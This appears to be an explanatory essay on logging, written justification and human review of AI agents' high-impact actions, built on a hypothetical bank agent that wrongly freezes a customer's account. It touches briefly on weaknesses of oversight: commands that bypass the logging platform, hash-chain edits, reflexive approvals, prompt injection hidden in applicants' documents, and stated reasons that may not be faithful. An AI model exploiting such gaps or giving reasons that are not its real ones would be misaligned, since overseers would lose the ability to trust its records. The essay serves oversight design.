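# Written justification and review of an AI system's high-impact actions

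## The practice: a record, a reason, a reviewer and a referral

Some organisations let their staff take drastic steps on their own judgement, provided they justify them in writing. A police officer who points a gun at someone fills in a form, and a doctor who overrides a guideline notes the reason in the patient's file. A superior reads the account and may refer it for investigation. Organisations now also give consequential work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan a task and carry it out through other software, such as a payments system or a customer database. Whether written justification and review can cover these agents too depends on what the practice involves, which is easiest to see in a single case.

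### One freeze in four steps

A hypothetical bank runs an AI agent that watches customers' accounts for fraud. The agent takes a million actions a day. Nearly all are small, such as looking up a balance, scoring a transfer or adding a note to a case file. But 5,000 times a day it freezes an account, and the customer cannot withdraw money or pay anyone until the bank lifts the freeze. At 16:12 one Friday, it freezes a baker's account, an hour after she received $9,400 from a sender she had never dealt with.

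The software around the agent logs the freeze, with the time, the account, the command and the fraud alert that triggered the agent. These entries go into the action record, the stored history of what the agent did, on whose authority, on what information and with what result. The bank can use the log to prove that the freeze happened and to find the account again, but not to tell whether the freeze was sensible.

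So the agent also writes a reason: the deposit is nine times larger than any the baker has received before, and the sender appears in two recent fraud reports. This is a written justification, a reason for one action that an agent or a person writes in words a reviewer can read. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, likewise calls for a record of why the agent acted as well as what happened. The reviewer can then check whether the two reports exist, whether they name this sender, and whether the bank's policy allows a freeze on that basis.

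On Monday a supervisor in the fraud department reads the log and the reason together. She opens the two reports, finds that they are about another person with a similar name, and lifts the freeze. In supervisor review, someone with authority over the system reads the record and can accept the action, reverse it or refer it. The log and the reason don't provide that authority. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability needs a forum, a body that can question an actor, judge the answer and require a correction. They argue that a log may be evidence before such a forum but cannot replace it.

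The supervisor has now seen four name mix-ups in a month, and her own team chose the name-matching tool, so she refers the case to an auditor outside the line of supervision. The auditor did not build, run or approve the system, and has no stake in the tool. The auditor pulls the records of every freeze that rested on a name match and compares cases that the supervisor saw one at a time.

Published work on agents covers the start of this sequence far better than the end. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found clear descriptions of traces or monitoring in 37, a checkpoint before a consequential action in 6, an independent checker in 4, a way to repair the damage in 2, and a way for a person to challenge the action in 1. One coder did the main coding, the two had picked the sample for its detail, and a company may well run controls it never describes.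 The counts therefore measure what people write about agents, which is still useful to anyone hoping to copy a working design.

### Which actions count as high-impact

Nobody can write up and review a million actions a day, so the bank must say which ones need it. A high-impact intervention is an action by an AI system that either materially affects a person, an organisation or a live system, or is hard to undo.

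Severity comes first, and governments have tests for it. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the US government's personnel office, OPM, sets a test of whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for instance, someone's access to a job. OPM says the output generally stops being a principal basis when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. That may be a fair way to decide which rules bind an agency, but it would be a poor way to decide which actions need a record, because the freeze stops the baker from paying her flour supplier even if a clerk has countersigned it.

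Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire for automated decisions, bases the impact level partly on how long a decision lasts and whether officials can reverse it. An older wording of the tool, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, put reversible and brief decisions at the bottom of the scale and irreversible and perpetual ones at the top. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, define reversal more strictly. They say exact restoration requires a full record of the prior state and existing authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

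The freeze meets the conditions on record and authority, since the bank knows what state the account was in and can unlock it. It fails the condition on outsiders once the baker's rent payment bounces and her landlord reacts. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, accordingly class holds and card blocks as partially reversible, and the release of a wire transfer as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi also warn against treating reversibility as a measure of severity, because an action may do serious harm before someone puts it right.

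An account freeze that is easy to lift can still harm customers who can't get anyone to lift it. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than 1 million accounts because of a faulty automated filter for suspect deposits. Customers lost access to all the money in their accounts for at least two weeks on average. According to the regulator's summary of the order, CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2022), less restrictive measures were available. JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank* reports that another large bank reached a settlement the same year, without admitting or denying allegations that its fraud program had wrongly frozen accounts holding unemployment benefits and made them difficult to unfreeze.

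Effects on third parties matter because the person who sets an agent to work often does not bear the result. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for agents' actions based partly on whether an effect reaches beyond the user's own objects to another party, and whether it gives anyone new standing access. The scale gives its top grade to sequences of growing severity, such as copying data out and then deleting it. This usefully corrects tests that look at one action at a time. Hsu and colleagues make a similar point about teams of agents, in which one agent retrieves the data, another constructs a transaction and another submits it, so no single agent carries out the whole action.

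If the bank sets the threshold too low and counts every note in a case file as high-impact, the 5,000 freezes are queued among hundreds of thousands of harmless entries, and reviewers start to approve actions without reading them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this approval fatigue and contrasts it with the opposite failure, in which too few prompts allow irreversible damage. If the bank sets the threshold too high, for example at account closures only, no one reviews the baker's freeze unless she complains.

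Waghmare and Sufi measured the trade-off by replaying recorded test runs of agents built on one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counting how often different rules would have required a person's approval. A rule covering only high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 requests over 1,209 harmless runs, and would have caught the damaging action in 9 of the 29 runs where an attack succeeded. A second rule, covering anything beyond reading, would have produced 1,895 requests and caught 18. Their own rule, which also tracks whether the agent has read data that a later web request might leak, would have caught all 29 with nine more requests than the second. That last gain depends entirely on treating web visits as possible leaks, and no person answered any of these requests. Still, the comparison suggests that what a rule checks can matter as much as how strict it is.

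Even with written definitions, people will classify actions differently. When Sufi rated 148 software tools against the project's draft list of reversibility classes, 75 of his ratings matched the list and 67 were higher. But an AI system had proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, which he approved in batches, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people judge independently.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a scheme used by Dayos, an automation firm. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by severity, by reversibility, and by whether a person could realistically review it at each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer reads a cross-section every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent may not handle the remaining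 10%, which include production deployments and security changes. The scheme is sensible in outline but has two weaknesses. It allows access requests automatically and forbids permission modifications, although the border between the two is not obvious. It also scores requests by whether review is feasible, which depends on the reviewer's available time and should not lower anyone's estimate of the harm.

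### Approval before an action, review after it

The supervisor in the example read the record on Monday, after the baker had gone a weekend without money. If the bank had required approval before each freeze, a person would have seen the agent's reason first and might have stopped the freeze. But in a case of real fraud, the wait for approval would have given the thief time to empty the account.

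*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) expresses this as the ratio of the time available for the decision to the time a competent person needs to review it. When the available time is shorter, nobody can approve each action, so the action must either be automated without approval or not be automated. Hsu and colleagues give the example of card-fraud systems, which accept or decline a payment within milliseconds, before a person hears of it. Approval makes most sense where a delay would do little damage and the harm from a mistake would last. IMDA suggests it for permanent data deletion, payments, messages to outsiders and unusual behaviour. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a checkpoint after a payment records consent too late, which would apply to a mistaken wire transfer.

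AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance for its cloud customers, sorts actions into those an agent takes alone, those it takes while notifying an operator, and those that wait for approval. A freeze fits the middle group rather well, provided the operator is on duty at the time and can lift it.

The reader's task also differs between the two kinds of review. Someone who approves an action in advance judges a forecast, usually under time pressure while the agent waits. Someone who reviews it afterwards may know how it turned out, because the baker has rung up or the sender's bank has confirmed a theft. Evidence about one kind of review therefore does not transfer easily to the other. A rule requiring approval also does not prove that approval takes place. Hsu and colleagues would classify a system by its approval log, so if people accept everything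 reflexively, the agent counts as one that works without approval of each action, whatever its settings. For high-risk actions, IMDA proposes that the approver also write a justification before accepting or rejecting, which at least slows the decision.

### What the review is for

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) lists several uses for records of agents' decisions, including finding failure points, assigning responsibility and making failures less likely to recur. In the bank example, a review can correct the baker's account, establish who is responsible for the mistake, or prevent another mix-up of names. These purposes favor different designs.

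To correct cases, the bank must find the wrong ones quickly, and all of them if possible. To improve the system, it needs only a fair sample, even a late one. To assign responsibility, it needs a record of who permitted what and a judge with no stake in the answer more than it needs speed or coverage. The bank cannot usefully discipline the agent, so it has to hold people responsible and question whoever chose the name-matching tool, set the threshold for a freeze or ignored earlier complaints.

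The purposes also differ in how faithful the written reason must be, meaning how closely it must reflect what produced the action. Researchers dispute how faithful models' stated reasons are. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a study of model rationales, argues that accountability has always rested on the explanation an actor offers to a forum, and that even a reason written after the event reveals a model's priorities. Such a reason may be enough in the baker's case, because the freeze can stand if the fraud reports are genuine and policy allows it, however the model reached its decision. An engineer who wants fewer bad freezes needs a faithful reason, because fixing a ground that played no part in the decision won't prevent them.

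### The human model, and two differences

The Police Advisory Commission's *Executive Review of Philadelphia Police Department’s Pointed Firearm Events* (2020) compared 13 US police agencies. Ten required officers to file a written report and notify a supervisor when they pointed a gun at someone, and in all ten the chain of command reviewed the incident. Baltimore requires the reviewing supervisor to be someone who was not involved in the incident. Cleveland forbids stock phrases such as "furtive movement" without supporting detail. Most of the ten use the reports to check compliance with policy, some feed them into early-warning systems for individual officers, and at least seven publish or analyse the figures yearly. The Commission cites research that associates the requirement with fewer deaths from police gunfire.

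Philadelphia had no such rule. In a case that led to a 2017 complaint, several officers drew their guns on an unarmed motorist. They filled in forms for the hold they used to restrain him but none for the guns. Months later, one of them told an investigator that she had drawn her gun only because the man punched her. The investigator upheld the complaint about her gun because he had found video. The Commission notes that such complaints are difficult to sustain without video or a written account.

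An AI agent can act far more often than the officer. Washington's police recorded 292 gun-pointings in all of 2018, while the invented bank's agent makes that many freezes in under an hour and a half. Full human review is possible at lower volumes. Hsu and colleagues cite the payments company Stripe, which merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after people have reviewed them. But that is fewer than 200 a day, compared with the bank's 5,000, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agents' work impractical at scale. The number of reviewers needed can be calculated from the volume, but having a superior read everything is not a general solution.

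The other difference is memory. In Detroit, a police supervisor goes to the scene, interviews the officer and looks for witnesses. The officer's memory may be poor or self-serving, as it may have been in Philadelphia, but it gives the supervisor something to test against the report. No employee was present when the agent froze the baker's account, so there is no witness to interview. If the supervisor reviewing the freeze asks the same model about it on Monday, the model composes a new answer from whatever text she supplies, with no memory of Friday. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that agents' long chains of actions may be difficult to reconstruct afterwards, and recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls and reasoning as well as results. Suppose the log shows only that the agent consulted two fraud reports, and a clerk corrected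 the name on both over the weekend. The supervisor then cannot tell whether the agent misread the reports or the reports were wrong when it read them.

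## What an action record must contain, in law and in design

If the bank had saved the two fraud reports as they stood at 16:12 on Friday, the supervisor could tell on Monday whether the agent had misread them. An action record therefore has to contain more than a list of commands. Laws, standards and published designs specify what else it should include, and they overlap a good deal. They are evidence of what lawmakers and engineers ask for, but none of them shows that a bank with better records freezes fewer innocent customers' accounts.

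### The fields, for one account freeze

Every entry about the baker's freeze needs the same case number, so that an auditor can find them all. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checks the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The system logged each tool call, but nothing in the log linked the call to an applicant, so an auditor who started from a refused application could not reliably find the checks behind it. The team then changed and retested every tool so that it would accept the case number and pass it on. They report that internal auditors could then reconstruct any case from its number. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu helped build the system, and outsiders can't check their account because the institution keeps its records confidential.

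The record also needs the request that prompted the agent to act, here a fraud alert, and the authority it acted under. An agent's technical access doesn't reliably show what it was authorized to do. Guda and his co-authors found their agents using logins whose permissions went far beyond any single task, and no job description justified those permissions. If the baker's bank gave its agent a login that can also close accounts, a log of successful commands would not show whether anyone meant the agent to close them. Shi and DiFranzo also ask when the authority expires.

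Each record should include the model and policy versions, because both change. In the credit deployment, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy was waiting for a person's sign-off, so the agent kept using the old one and put customers through a check they no longer needed. Internal auditors noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The paper describes the sign-off step both as the cause of this failure and as the remedy that followed it, so the order of events is unclear. If each record includes the policy version, a bank can at least find every customer affected by an outdated rule.

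The answer to the supervisor's question about the fraud reports depends on what the agent had read. Guda and colleagues' design stores an identifier, a time and a digital fingerprint for each policy document that the agent retrieves. A fingerprint would show that the fraud reports had changed by Monday, but the bank would have to keep a copy for the supervisor to see Friday's wording. If one agent looks up documents and another decides, the bank must also save the messages between them, or nobody can tell which document contributed to the decision.

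The approver field should hold a name or the word "none", since a blank could also mean that the platform failed to record the approver. The result should state whether the command worked and what followed from the freeze. The baker also needs a way to challenge the freeze. Shi and DiFranzo argue that this begins with an identifier she can quote, so that she can find the event without seeing the bank's internal systems.

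By Monday morning, the completed record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | F-20931 | Platform |
| Request | Fraud alert on a $9,400 deposit, Friday 16:10 | Platform |
| Authority | Fraud policy, section 12: the agent may freeze accounts but not close them | Platform |
| Versions | Model release 7; fraud policy 4.2, in force since 1 September | Platform |
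| Information read | The alert, a year of deposits and two fraud reports, with copies saved at 16:11 | Platform |
| Stated reason | Deposit nine times larger than any before; sender appears in two fraud reports (16:12:03) | Agent |
| Tool call | Freeze account ending 4471 (16:12:05) | Platform |
| Approver | None; the head of fraud operations answers for agent freezes | Platform |
| Result | Freeze confirmed 16:12:06; rent payment refused on Saturday | Platform |
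| Route of appeal | Notice sent at 16:13 with the case number and the fraud desk's telephone number; desk opens Monday at 9:00 | Platform |
| Review | Monday 10:40: both reports concern another person with a similar name; freeze lifted; case referred to audit | Supervisor |

### Who writes the record, and when

The agent should write only its reason for acting. A language model can get details wrong when it describes its own actions, as it can in any other text. It might report a freeze on the account ending 4417 when the command went to 4471, or report that a freeze succeeded when it failed. The platform, the software that passes the agent's commands to the bank's systems, handles the command and can record the account number and time directly. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* describes a design like this, in which code wrapped around each tool writes an entry before the tool runs, after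 it finishes and when it fails. The sample code stores the time, the session, the action and the stage it has reached, but not the reason, which the design calls for.

Writing an entry before the command runs helps the reviewer if the system crashes halfway. The log shows that a freeze started but not that it ended, so the reviewer knows to check the account. Guda and colleagues also log commands that the platform refused, such as an attempt to use a tool outside the agent's permissions. The log misses any command that bypasses the platform, such as an engineer's script that calls the freeze function directly. Guda and colleagues consider such routes the main way their design fails in practice.

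The platform can also hold back the freeze until the agent has saved its reason. A reason saved at 16:12:03 can draw only on what the agent had by then, while one the supervisor requests on Monday may also draw on the baker's complaint and the corrected reports. The later answer may help her understand the case, but it belongs in the record as a new entry with its own time and should never replace Friday's. Even a reason saved before the freeze may not be the true one, a problem researchers have studied in experiments.

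People do not necessarily keep better records than AI agents. Before the credit product used agents, human reviewers left free-form notes in several systems, and in some cases nobody could later work out what had led to a refusal. The people who built the product say the agents' structured output satisfied later internal reviews more consistently.

### Making later edits visible

The international research agenda that scientists agreed on in Singapore in 2026 includes auditability among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while it runs and afterwards. The logs should include even the plans that the agent rejected. The organisation that deploys the agent should protect the logs against tampering, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep their logs consistent.

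A common protection against tampering is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, the fingerprint mentioned above. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. The platform builds the chain as it writes:

1. It saves the fraud alert as entry 1 and computes its hash, say 7c1e. (Real hashes are much longer.)
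2. It saves the agent's reason as entry 2, adds 7c1e to the text, and computes the hash of the two together, say a940.
3. It saves the freeze as entry 3, adds a940, and computes 0b5d. Every later entry includes the hash before it in the same way.

Suppose that on Sunday an employee changes "two fraud reports" in entry 2 to "three". Anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 2 now gets, say, 52f8 instead of the stored a940. If the employee overwrites a940 with 52f8, the stored hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because it was computed using a940. To hide the change, the employee has to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end of the chain.

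Someone who controls the whole store can do that quickly. So the bank must regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside its control, such as an external auditor who receives it every hour. If the auditor holds the hash from 17:00 on Friday, a chain rewritten later won't reproduce it. An edit made between 16:12 and 17:00 could still go unnoticed. And even when the chain reveals an edit, it can't be used to restore the old text or identify who changed it.

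The chain cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. If the name-matching tool wrongly reports that the sender appears in two fraud reports, the platform saves that result and the chain protects the error like any other entry. The chain also cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Guda and colleagues number the entries in each case so that a missing number reveals a deleted entry, but the numbering won't expose an entry that was filed under the wrong case or never written. Their guarantees assume that the log resists tampering.

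### The EU's AI Act

The main record-keeping duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. It mostly leaves open what the logs must contain. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, and these include the period of each use and the people who verified a match. The Singapore agenda counts the Act among rules that are converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs, but Article 12 does not mention tampering.

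Article 19 requires the provider, usually the system's developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, which here is the bank. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The six-month minimum is short for a customer who learns only in the eighth month that she was refused a loan because of an old fraud flag.

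Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with stronger measures for more autonomous systems. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. This does not require them to approve each action in advance, so a bank could comply by having a supervisor read the records afterwards, provided she can halt the agent.

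These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Guda and colleagues report that the Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Article 86 relies on the same list. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. To explain a decision months later, a bank needs to have kept the grounds for it.

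The baker may not benefit from any of this, because the list includes systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The same bank could therefore have to explain why it refused her a loan but not why it froze her account, although the freeze might do her more damage. European data protection law may help her more, because its rule on solely automated decisions does not depend on the AI Act's list. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself fall under that rule when a lender draws strongly on it.

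### American and British rules

US credit law comes closer to requiring a written justification. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Giving a plausible reason breaks the rule if another factor led to the decision. Guda and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause such a breach by hiding an instruction in an applicant's documents, because the lender would then give reasons that were not the real ones. In 2025 the US consumer finance regulator withdrew a circular that had applied the requirement to AI, but the requirement is still in the regulation. Because it concerns credit, it would not normally cover a freeze on the baker's deposits.

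Federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact AI" and uses much the same "principal basis" test as the personnel office's hiring guidance. Agencies must test these systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The assessment covers a use of AI as a whole, so an agency could write a thorough one and still have no record of why the system acted as it did in a particular person's case.

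In *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its contacts with industry. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA proposes no new rules and asks firms for decisions they can explain and for human oversight that is more than box-ticking. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them, and when risks emerged there was no clear way to challenge a decision. Others had no formal process for testing and approving a use of AI, which left gaps in documentation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the paper contains 20 short case studies, and the FCA calls its examples illustrative. They therefore don't show how common these failings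 are.

The examples are still relevant to particular fields in the record. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to say who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable, which may call for two names in the record. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) interprets the guidance to mean that customers should understand what role AI plays and what options they have if something goes wrong, so the baker's notice would need to cover both. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that incident reporting must include near-misses, which is a good reason to log commands that a platform blocks.

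The FCA told firms in October that it would work on a framework for agents in finance, covering their identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November with expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises the message as a reminder that regulatory duties stay with the business and its senior managers. A bank is therefore unlikely to escape responsibility for the baker's freeze by blaming its agent.

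### A complete record of a wrong decision

It is fair to object that a complete log explains nothing. Guda and colleagues half concede the point. Their design includes a software check that gathers all the entries for a case and sends it to a person if anything is missing. They prove that a case passes exactly when it meets five conditions:

- every entry carries the case number
- the agent used only permitted tools
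- it applied the current policy
- the model saw no unredacted personal data
- the grounds for the decision can be put back together

The proof is sound enough, but it depends heavily on the assumptions that every command goes through the platform and that the lists of permissions and current policies are correct. A case can also pass when the decision is wrong, as the paper notes. An agent that correctly applied the right policy to the wrong person, as happened to the baker, could satisfy all five conditions.

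Shi and DiFranzo press the objection further. They worry that a company with detailed logs will leave customers to prove an error after the moment to prevent it has passed. Their remedy is a set of seven questions about a single action, here answered from the baker's record:

| Stage | Question | Answer for the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and until when? | The fraud policy allows freezes; the record gives no expiry date |
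| Action | Which change mattered? | The freeze at 16:12:05 |
| Trace | What connects the request to the effect? | One case number and saved copies of both reports |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone still have stopped it? | Nowhere before the freeze |
| Validation | What independent evidence checked it? | None until Monday |
| Recovery | How can the bank repair the effect? | It can lift the freeze, but the rent is already late |
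| Contestation | How can an affected person get a review? | By telephone from Monday; the landlord has no route |

The record covers the action and the trace well and permission almost completely, but it covers poorly everything that might have helped the baker over the weekend. The supervisor can see those gaps only because the record shows that nobody approved the freeze and that the desk was closed. The objection is right that a log does not justify or repair anything, but without one the supervisor could not have established what went wrong. Shi and DiFranzo don't expect every action to need all seven stages, since looking up a balance leaves nothing to undo. They also haven't tested whether organisations that ask these questions make fewer mistakes or correct them sooner.

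### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is the smaller expense. If each of the agent's million daily actions leaves 200 kilobytes of text, the records take up 200 gigabytes a day and about 36 terabytes in six months, which would fit on a few large hard drives. The 5,000 freezes account for only one gigabyte a day. Searching also takes little work, however large the store becomes, because a reviewer with the case number retrieves only that case's entries.

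Privacy is a bigger problem, because a full transcript of the agent's work contains customers' payments, employees' actions and possibly passwords, which makes the log worth stealing. Shi and DiFranzo warn that developers and auditors may gain access to private material they don't need. They would keep one underlying record and give each reader a limited view of it. The baker would see the freeze, its stated basis, the office responsible and her remedy, while an auditor would see policy versions, permissions and any overrides. They also suggest setting retention periods by type of action and preserving a record once someone disputes it. The bank could then delete records of routine balance checks early, where the law allows, and keep records of freezes for years.

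Redaction reduces the exposure but can remove details needed to decide or review a case. In Guda and colleagues' system, software replaced personal details with tokens before the model saw them, and the institution kept the key. The model lacked the context for some unusual cases, so those went to people instead. Redaction would also have been a problem in the baker's case, because the mistake was in a name and a reviewer who saw only tokens would have had little chance of spotting it.

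Deleting an old entry also breaks every later link in a hash chain. The bank can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only its hash in the chain. When the bank later deletes the two fraud reports, the chain still verifies, but nobody can then check what the agent read.

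## The arithmetic of reviewing many actions and referring some for audit

A bank that keeps a full record of every freeze still needs people to read the records. Suppose that 10 of the agent's 5,000 daily freezes are wrongful, meaning that the bank's policy, applied to the right person, would not have allowed them. Suppose too that a reviewer needs ten minutes per record and can read carefully for six hours a day. A real bank would replace these assumptions with its own figures.

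### Reading every record

Reading all 5,000 records takes 50,000 minutes, or 833 hours, so the bank needs about 139 reviewers on duty every day. If each works five days a week, it needs about 195 on the payroll, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. A large bank could pay for that, but the reviewers would find it hard to stay alert, because each would read 36 records a day and come across a wrongful freeze only about once in 14 working days.

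Reviewing each freeze before it takes effect requires as many hours as reviewing it afterwards, but at less convenient times. On average, 208 freezes arrive every hour, enough to keep about 35 people busy around the clock. If review happens afterwards, reviewers can read Friday night's freezes on Saturday morning.

The bank could also cut the time for each record to two minutes, and would then need only 28 reviewers. But the supervisor who lifted the baker's freeze had to open two fraud reports and compare the people in them, which she could hardly have done in two minutes.

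### Reading a random sample

If a fraction p of the freezes has a certain fault, n records picked at random are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that affects one freeze in a thousand, a sample of 100 gives a chance of about 10%, a sample of 1,000 gives 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. When p is small, the sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by p. The formula holds only if the reader recognises the fault whenever it is there. A reader who recognises it 60% of the time needs about 5,000 records for the same 95% chance.

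Reviewing a 1% sample takes much less time. The bank reads 50 records a day, which takes a little over eight hours, and after 60 days it has read 3,000. With 10 wrongful freezes a day, it should find about six in the sample and estimate an error rate of 0.2%. Because six is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.07% and 0.44%, or 4 to 22 wrongful freezes a day. That is precise enough to show whether the agent has become much worse. But the agent has wrongly frozen 600 accounts over those 60 days, and the reviewers have read the records of only about six. The sample therefore helps the bank improve its system but does almost nothing for the affected customers.

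The bank can learn more from the same amount of reading if it knows where faults are likely. Suppose that 200 of the day's freezes are based on a name match and that all ten wrongful ones are among them. Reading a random 59 of those 200 would take about ten hours and give at least a 95% chance of finding a wrongful one. A sample from all 5,000 would need about 1,500 records to give the same chance. The bank still has to sample the other freezes, because it may be wrong about where the faults are.

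Reviewers should not pick the sample. An article on AI agents at the legal news site Mondaq recommends random samples that bypass the normal review queue, so that reviewers can't anticipate which outputs will be checked. A bank could have a second team read the sampled outputs.

### Letting software choose what people read

Triage software checks every freeze and passes only the suspicious ones to people. For instance, it could flag any freeze where the date of birth in the fraud report differs from the sender's. Assume the software flags 90% of unjustified freezes and wrongly flags 2% of justified ones.

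The software then flags 9 of the 10 wrongful freezes and about 100 of the 4,990 justified ones. Reviewers receive 109 cases, which take 18 hours to read, or about three people's time. The software wrongly flags only one justified freeze in 50, but justified freezes outnumber wrongful ones by 499 to 1, so eleven flags in twelve are false alarms.

The reviewers make mistakes of their own. If they recognise 60% of the nine wrongful freezes in front of them, the bank lifts about five, and the other five customers stay locked out. Only experiments on reviewers can supply a realistic figure in place of the 60%, but the comparison with other methods is useful whatever the exact value:

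| Method | Records read per day | Hours per day | Wrongful freezes caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 5,000 | 833 | 6 |
| Random 1% sample | 50 | 8 | 0.06, or one every 17 days |
| Triage, then human review | 109 | 18 | 5.4 |

Triage misses less than one additional wrongful case a day and saves more than 800 hours. The table assumes that reviewers are equally good at both jobs, but they may not be. A reviewer who sees one wrongful case in every twelve may check more carefully than one who sees one in 500, or may get used to dismissing flags.

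Reviewers account for most of the wrongful cases that are still missed. Perfect detection by the software would raise the number caught each day from 5.4 to 6, while reviewers who recognised 90% of the wrongful cases they read would raise it to about 8. So a bank in this position should probably give reviewers more time and better records before it buys better software. AWS suggests that each approval request include the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the run's history, which would save the reviewer from searching for them.

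The false alarm rate largely determines the reviewers' workload. If it rises from 2% to 5%, the software flags about 259 freezes a day, but three reviewers can read only 108. The backlog passes 1,000 within a week. AWS advises customers to monitor queue length and set a time limit, after which the case goes to a second reviewer or the system applies a safe default. For an account freeze, the safe default isn't obvious, since lifting the freeze could help either the baker or a thief.

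### Checking the triage itself

Each day the software leaves about 4,891 freezes unflagged, and one of them is wrongful. If the bank reads a random 100 of these every day, it finds a wrongful one about once every 49 days. Each find takes more than 800 hours of reading, about as long as reading all of one day's freezes. If reviewers recognise 60% of the wrongful freezes they read, the bank finds one about every 82 days.

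Reading a sample of the unflagged freezes finds little while the software works well, but it can reveal when the software gets worse. Suppose the agent makes 30 wrongful freezes a day and the software still flags only nine. The flagged cases look exactly as before, so a bank that reads nothing else cannot tell that the software is catching 30% of wrongful freezes rather than 90%. But the unflagged freezes now include 21 wrongful ones, and a careful reader of 100 a day finds one every two or three days. A sudden run of these finds is a good warning, even though reading the sample rescues few customers.

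Another reason to give flagged cases a second look is that the first reviewers wrongly clear three or four of the nine wrongful freezes they receive each day. If a second reader spends just over three hours a day reading a random 20 of the 104 or so cleared cases, and also recognises 60% of the wrongful freezes among them, she finds one every two or three days. She may find fewer, because the cases the first reviewers got wrong are probably the difficult ones. A sample of unflagged freezes cannot reveal these mistakes, since no reviewer has seen those cases.

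With both checks, the bank's reviewers read for a total of about 38 hours a day, so it needs six or seven of them. The bank must also consider how long it can wait to find a problem. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a study of inspections under formal agreements, uses the term "critical time" for the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to serve its purpose. A wait of 49 days is far too long for a customer with rent due, but it may be soon enough for a bank that reviews its triage software every quarter.

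### Reviewing one rule in place of a thousand actions

Reviewers can also examine a decision once rather than every action that follows from it. Suppose that 1,000 of the day's freezes apply the same rule, which freezes an account if a deposit is more than five times larger than any before and the sender appears in two fraud reports. Reading those records takes 167 hours every day, while three people spending two days on the rule use 36 hours once. They can also raise questions that no single record would prompt, such as whether the rule freezes the account of every small business that wins its first big order.

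Wrongly accepting a rule can do more harm than wrongly accepting one record, because the rule may fail hundreds of customers a day. Wells Fargo's faulty filter is an example of one bad rule affecting many customers. The agent can also get the facts of a case wrong under an approved rule, as it did in the baker's case. The bank therefore still has to sample individual freezes, and to review the rule again whenever the policy, the model or the source of the fraud reports changes.

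Actions can also be grouped for approval before the agent takes them. If the agent proposes to lift 1,000 account freezes after a faulty update, a supervisor can review the list of accounts and the rule used to choose them, and approve both together. The platform then has to stop the agent if it touches an account that is not on the list, because the supervisor has not approved that action.

### How a hospital explained 94% of its accesses

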